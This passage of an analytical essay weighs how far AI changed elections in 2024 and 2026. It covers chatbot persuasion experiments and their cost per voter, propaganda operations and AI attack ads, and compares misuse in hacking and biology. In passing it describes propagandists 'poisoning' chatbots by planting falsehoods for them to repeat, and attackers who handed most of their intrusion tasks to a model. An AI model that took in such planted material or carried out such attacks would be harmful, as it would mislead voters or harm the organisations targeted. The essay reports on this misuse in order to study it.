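Changing people's opinions about a policy also doesn't necessarily lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, signing rose by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This suggests that chatbots could raise turnout among sympathisers even without changing anyone's mind. However,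 signing a petition in the middle of a paid survey takes much less effort than voting, so the effect on voting may not be as large.

### The price of a persuaded voter

All these experiments ensure that participants see the message, which campaigns can't do with voters. The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as having two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The number of people persuaded is therefore the number exposed multiplied by the share who accept. Experiments with paid participants measure only that share.

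Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with 10,417 people comparing Claude chatbots with persuasive videos made by humans. In the first, the chatbots and the videos each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. The second used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbots again did no better than the videos.

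The team then estimated costs outside the laboratory. For advertisements, it used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, which campaign professionals had reported from 2024, or 5 cents a view. Viewers at home pay less attention than participants in a study, so the team assumed that only 1 percent of the 5-point effect would survive. That leaves 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter.

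A chatbot needs someone willing to talk to it. The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat, and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64, and recruiting them through the survey company Prolific lowered it to $2.39. Chen and colleagues assumed that these conversations would keep the full 5-point effect:

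$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74, and $2.39 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $48 per persuaded voter.

Chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues cut the effect of advertising by 99 percent and left the effect of chatbots unchanged. They had asked 12 experts how much of the advertising effect would survive in real YouTube advertisements, and they deliberately used the lowest answer, 1 percent, to be conservative about advertising. The median answer was 14 percent and the highest was 60 percent. The figures in the table below are recalculated from the paper's inputs and do not appear in the paper.

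| Share of the 5-point effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter, advertisements | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341–526 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement figure from the first row and the chatbot figure from the last. At the experts' median estimate, advertisements cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than even a chatbot that keeps its full effect. Advertisements become cheaper than that chatbot once they keep more than about 2 percent of their laboratory effect.

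Using the same percentage for both would reduce the chatbot estimate too much, because someone who types replies is paying attention. Some reduction is still reasonable, since the people the team recruited through social media engaged less with the chatbot than those from Prolific. The $7 figure is also hard to believe. At that price, a campaign could have bought Trump's entire margin in Wisconsin for about $210,000, which doesn't fit with Kalla and Broockman's average of zero. None of these figures is really the price of a vote, and part of the explanation for the $7 is that the 5 points measure support for a tuition policy, which is much easier to change than a vote for president.

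Chen, Kalla and Le found in August 2025 that four newer chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, against 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the chatbots' cost per persuaded voter by about a third. The experts' answers about advertising differ by a factor of 60, so the uncertainty about real audiences is still much larger than the improvement in the models.

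The limit on how many people a chatbot could persuade is easier to trust than the prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, 73 (0.9 percent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people nationwide, even if the effect of each conversation never faded. Reversing the 2024 presidential result would have required about twice that many voters to switch sides, all in three states.

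### Chatbots in real campaigns

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of American campaigns that text voters using chatbots, which record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. In the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor hired the company Convos to message more than a million voters. This produced just over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* says another firm reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts.

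Both rates are close to 1 percent, about what Chen and colleagues got from social media. The companies may have reported flattering figures, and they may define a conversation differently, but the similar rates suggest that few people accept an unexpected invitation to discuss politics with a machine. Even at 10 votes gained per 100 conversations, the Wisconsin effort would have won Taylor about 1,000 votes in a race she won by a large margin. The number of conversations doesn't show whether the effort won her any votes. To find out, a campaign would have to withhold the texts from a random part of its list.

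This kind of campaigning barely existed in 2024, so large effects from it don't contradict the verdict that AI changed little that year. Convos launched only in 2025, and the known AI cases of 2024 were overwhelmingly images, recordings, videos and articles that people saw in passing, not long exchanges with a chatbot instructed to win them over. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans now ask chatbots about elections unprompted, so the low response to invitations may matter less in future.

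## What 2024 implies for arguments about AI misuse

The warnings about elections are one case of a general argument that people also make about AI and hacking, fraud or biological weapons. It has four steps:

1. Cost: AI makes an attack cheaper or better.
2. Attempts: more people therefore try the attack, or the same people try it more often.
3. Reach: the extra attempts get to their targets.
4. Harm: the targets suffer harm they would otherwise have escaped.

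The conclusion needs all four steps, and the quantity at stake is AI's marginal risk, which is the difference between two totals:

marginal risk = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product, without AI).

Suppose a propaganda site publishes 100 articles a month and each is read 1,000 times, for a total of 100,000 readings. AI lets the site publish 200. If each article is still read 1,000 times, the total doubles. If the same readers divide the same amount of reading among more articles, each is read 500 times and the total stays at 100,000. The site doubles its attempts to influence people in both cases, but its influence grows only if total readings increase.

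### Where the argument broke down in 2024

The step about cost held, as the $1 fake recording of Biden showed. The best evidence that cheaper production leads to more attempts comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after its operators began using a language model. BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers had exposed the site in December 2023. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the team examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

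Comparing one site before and after can't rule out other causes, such as a bigger budget. Still, another Russian campaign, Operation Overload, followed the same pattern. It produced 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with AI tools, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Lower costs may also bring in new suppliers. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios that AI was cutting the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

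Neither a doubled output nor 587 posts shows that more people read the material, and the argument mostly failed on reach. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024), OpenAI described five operations that had used its models. It rated each on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and none scored above 2, meaning the posts had not reached a wide audience. In October 2024 the company said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, and had seen none build a viral audience with the help of its models. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that misuse of its products had little effect, and it can describe only the operations it caught, which may have been less skilful than those it missed.

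*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a later Iranian operation whose operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories. The operation relied on the outlets' existing audiences, but AI produced articles good enough to get past their editors.

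The harm AI misuse did in 2024 depended on the kind of attack. Nobody found a measurable effect on a national result, but sexual deepfakes harmed women in politics, and that harm didn't depend on reaching a large audience or deceiving anyone. The usual warnings, which focused on deception, may also have described the wrong use of AI. Daepp (2025) and eight co-authors interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, along with Indian influencers and political consultants who make AI content. They found that deception was neither the main reason people used AI for propaganda nor the main way it had an effect, and that the word "deepfakes" had skewed the expectations and priorities of people trying to counter AI propaganda.

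### The sceptics' inference

Sceptics infer from 2024 and from earlier alarms about AI misuse that the next one will probably be wrong too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of fake news articles and automated abuse. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and commentators predicted a wave of spam and disinformation that nobody has since documented. Simon and Altay add that better tools will not make people want more misinformation, which is another reason to expect the pattern to continue.

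Two false alarms are not much evidence against later warnings, and the one about GPT-2 was partly just early. Fake news sites filled with machine-written articles, such as DCWeekly, appeared a few years later, once the models were good enough. The point about demand is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. But it applies to content that people choose to read, and much less to advertisements that a campaign pays to show them.

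The sceptics also argue that alarm about AI does harm. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2024) that panic about AI could damage democracy by teaching people to distrust genuine information. Simon and Altay worry that a focus on AI draws attention away from older threats, such as politicians who lie or intimidate election officials. By March 2026 the public was alarmed too. In a Marist University survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about that year's midterm elections. It is hard to tell how much of that expectation came from warnings and how much from seeing AI fakes. If warnings do make people doubt real footage, they enlarge the liar's dividend, and the people issuing them should take that harm into account.

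### Replies to the sceptics

One year is a small sample, even with more than 60 national votes in it. Suppose AI had a 5 percent chance of deciding any one election. The chance that it would decide none of 60 is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 1 in 22.

The lack of any known case in 60 elections is evidence against a risk as high as 5 percent that generative AI decides a given election. At a risk of 1 percent, however, 60 elections without a case would be more likely than not (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55), and AI would still decide about one election in a year with 100 of them. The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it assumes that someone would have noticed a decisive effect and treats the elections as independent, even though they all took place with the same generation of tools.

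Preparation may also have helped. PolitiFact reports that sixteen US states passed laws about AI in elections and campaigns, and that the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, gave election officials a toolkit for communicating amid fabricated information. AI companies refused many requests for images of candidates. A warning can look mistaken afterwards because it led people to prepare. But this argument can excuse any failed prediction, so it needs to be tested. It also doesn't easily explain why cheap fakes, which restrictions on AI tools did nothing to prevent, didn't visibly decide elections in 2024 either.

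A third reply is that AI has changed. The AI-generated posts and videos of 2024 had to compete for attention, whereas people now ask chatbots questions directly. The elections since 2024 offer some evidence on all three replies.

### The elections of 2025 and the US midterms of 2026

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. Stockwell (2025) writes in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* that AI tools had evolved rapidly since 2024. The threats in the title differ from the viral fakes that dominated earlier warnings. In a deepfake scam, someone uses a politician's face to take people's money. Propagandists poison a chatbot by planting falsehoods where it will pick them up and repeat them. A list of famous deepfakes would miss most cases of both.

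The US midterms of November 2026 are a better test than 2024 of what a large volume of AI content does, because campaigns used far more of it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by May. Its September update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), raised the count to at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on showing them. By October the count had reached 220 and spending was more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the final spending figure and reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the advertisements.

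Many AI campaign videos were deceptive, or close to it. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". More than 70 percent of the videos carried no notice that AI was used (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

The Wesleyan researchers consider their count too low because they relied on news reports, AI disclaimers and telltale visuals to find the advertisements. The dollar total, however, can overstate AI's role. It covers the cost of showing the advertisements, not making them, and presumably includes the full amount for any advertisement "enhanced" with AI. The 220 advertisements found by October cost an average of about $620,000 each to show. Campaigns paid to reach viewers, as they do with any commercial. At the advertising price Chen and colleagues used, $50 per 1,000 views,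 $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion views.

The marginal risk of an AI-made attack ad is how much more harm it does than the conventional ad that would otherwise have run. In *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026), Republicans said that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make, though some operatives feared that voters would find them annoying or dishonest. Field experiments have found that campaign advertising and contact barely change votes in general elections, so an AI ad would have to be far more persuasive than an ordinary one to matter much.

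There is much less evidence that AI advertisements affected the midterms than that there were many of them. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) described their electoral impact as "yet to be seen" in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. Republicans' allies ran nearly all of these advertisements. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted, according to *After the Vote*, a review by Open Measures, a company that monitors social media. If the advertisements had caused a large late swing to the Republicans, the polls must have underestimated the Democrats by even more than the result suggests. A large national swing is therefore unlikely, but this is weak evidence about any single race. The result also doesn't show that the advertisements backfired, since Republicans might have lost by more without them.

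Headlines about AI shaping the midterms often refer to AI as a political issue, though they can give the impression that deepfakes swayed voters. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), for example, reports that opposition to data centers helped decide key races.

False claims of election fraud were plentiful, but the ones Open Measures describes didn't need AI. Thousands of accounts presented real power cuts and machine errors as sabotage, then called the reported totals statistically implausible. The rumours faded after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, and his later posts questioning the vote did not revive them widely or bring people onto the streets. Trump's statement apparently affected the amount of harm more than the number of false posts did.

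The 2026 midterms are evidence against one interpretation of 2024, that campaigns had little use for AI-made attacks, because spending on such attacks rose more than 3,000-fold in two years. The sceptics' main claim, that more content need not mean more influence, still holds up fairly well. The midterms don't settle whether defences matter, because some defences were strengthened while others were weakened. At least 29 states had laws on AI in campaign advertising by 2026, and AI companies set up election war rooms, as Newton (2026) reports in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*. Meanwhile, the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with private companies.

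### Chatbots with an audience of their own

Chatbots have so far played a smaller role in elections than their popularity suggests. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. The two surveys used different questions. The search summaries matter because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot.

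Most people ask for facts, such as the election date, far more often than they ask whom to vote for. In an audit that Bode and Groome describe, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most answers about who may vote, and when, where and how to do it, were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish. Eight percent of American adults is roughly 20 million people. If each asked one such question, an error rate of 5 to 8 percent would produce 1 million to 1.6 million wrong answers. Many would be harmless, and people would catch others in time, but someone given a wrong deadline can miss the chance to vote.

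Those errors are accidents. Someone who wanted to misuse a chatbot that voters already consult would not need to find an audience but would have to corrupt its answers. Campaigns have begun trying to influence chatbots' answers by legal means. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks what language models write about candidates and recommends ways to change it, and a Republican group has published research on the sources that models cite. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots between February and August 2026. According to Ahmed, the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had created it themselves.

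### Hacking and biology

The limits on the effect of election misinformation don't apply to every kind of AI misuse. A commentary published on the cybersecurity site CISO2CISO argues that voters' resistance to persuasion has no equivalent in computer security. A fake call from a chief executive only has to seem genuine long enough for an employee to make a payment, and it can do that without changing the employee's beliefs about anything important.

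Hacking also doesn't depend on winning an audience. A hacker who tries 1,000 networks instead of 100 has more chances to find a weak one, and a single success can be enough. AI is good at making many such attempts. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* summarises a November 2025 Anthropic report on a campaign against roughly thirty companies and government agencies. According to the report, the attackers gave 80 to 90 percent of their tasks to Anthropic's model Claude and sometimes broke in.

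A year later such attacks were common. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Here lower costs did lead to more attempts, and the harm depends mainly on how well the targets have protected themselves.

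In biology, the evidence suggests that AI misuse faces an obstacle at the first step, the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from AI models. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did not measurably help, perhaps because much of the work depends on practical skill. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

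These cases suggest that different things limit misuse in each domain: audience and persuasion in elections, the target's defences in hacking, and the attacker's practical ability in biology. None of these sources draws this comparison, which is an inference from very different kinds of evidence. If it is right, the quiet elections of 2024 are a poor reason to dismiss warnings about hacking, and the rise in hacking is a poor reason to revive the predictions about deepfakes. Either inference would require showing that the same thing limits both kinds of misuse. Some limits may also weaken as models improve, since better models may well give a novice better instructions even though they don't give voters more time.

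### How risk assessments treat persuasion

The second *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review published in February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 governments, concludes that AI-made content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. It also concludes that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely, and that such use may increase as the models improve. These conclusions fit the evidence from 2024, though the review came out before most of the AI advertising for the 2026 midterms.

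AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 to govern dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity and biological threats. The company removed it in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its usage policies, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that meet several criteria, including that the harm be "net new", a requirement close to marginal risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations.

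OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for the images and posts of 2024, which added little to what propagandists could already do. Google DeepMind's category fits the chatbot experiments better, because it concerns what a model can achieve over the course of a conversation. A threshold for severe harm would probably not cover the most common political use of AI in 2026, which is paid attack ads that are misleading but no more persuasive than the ads they replaced.
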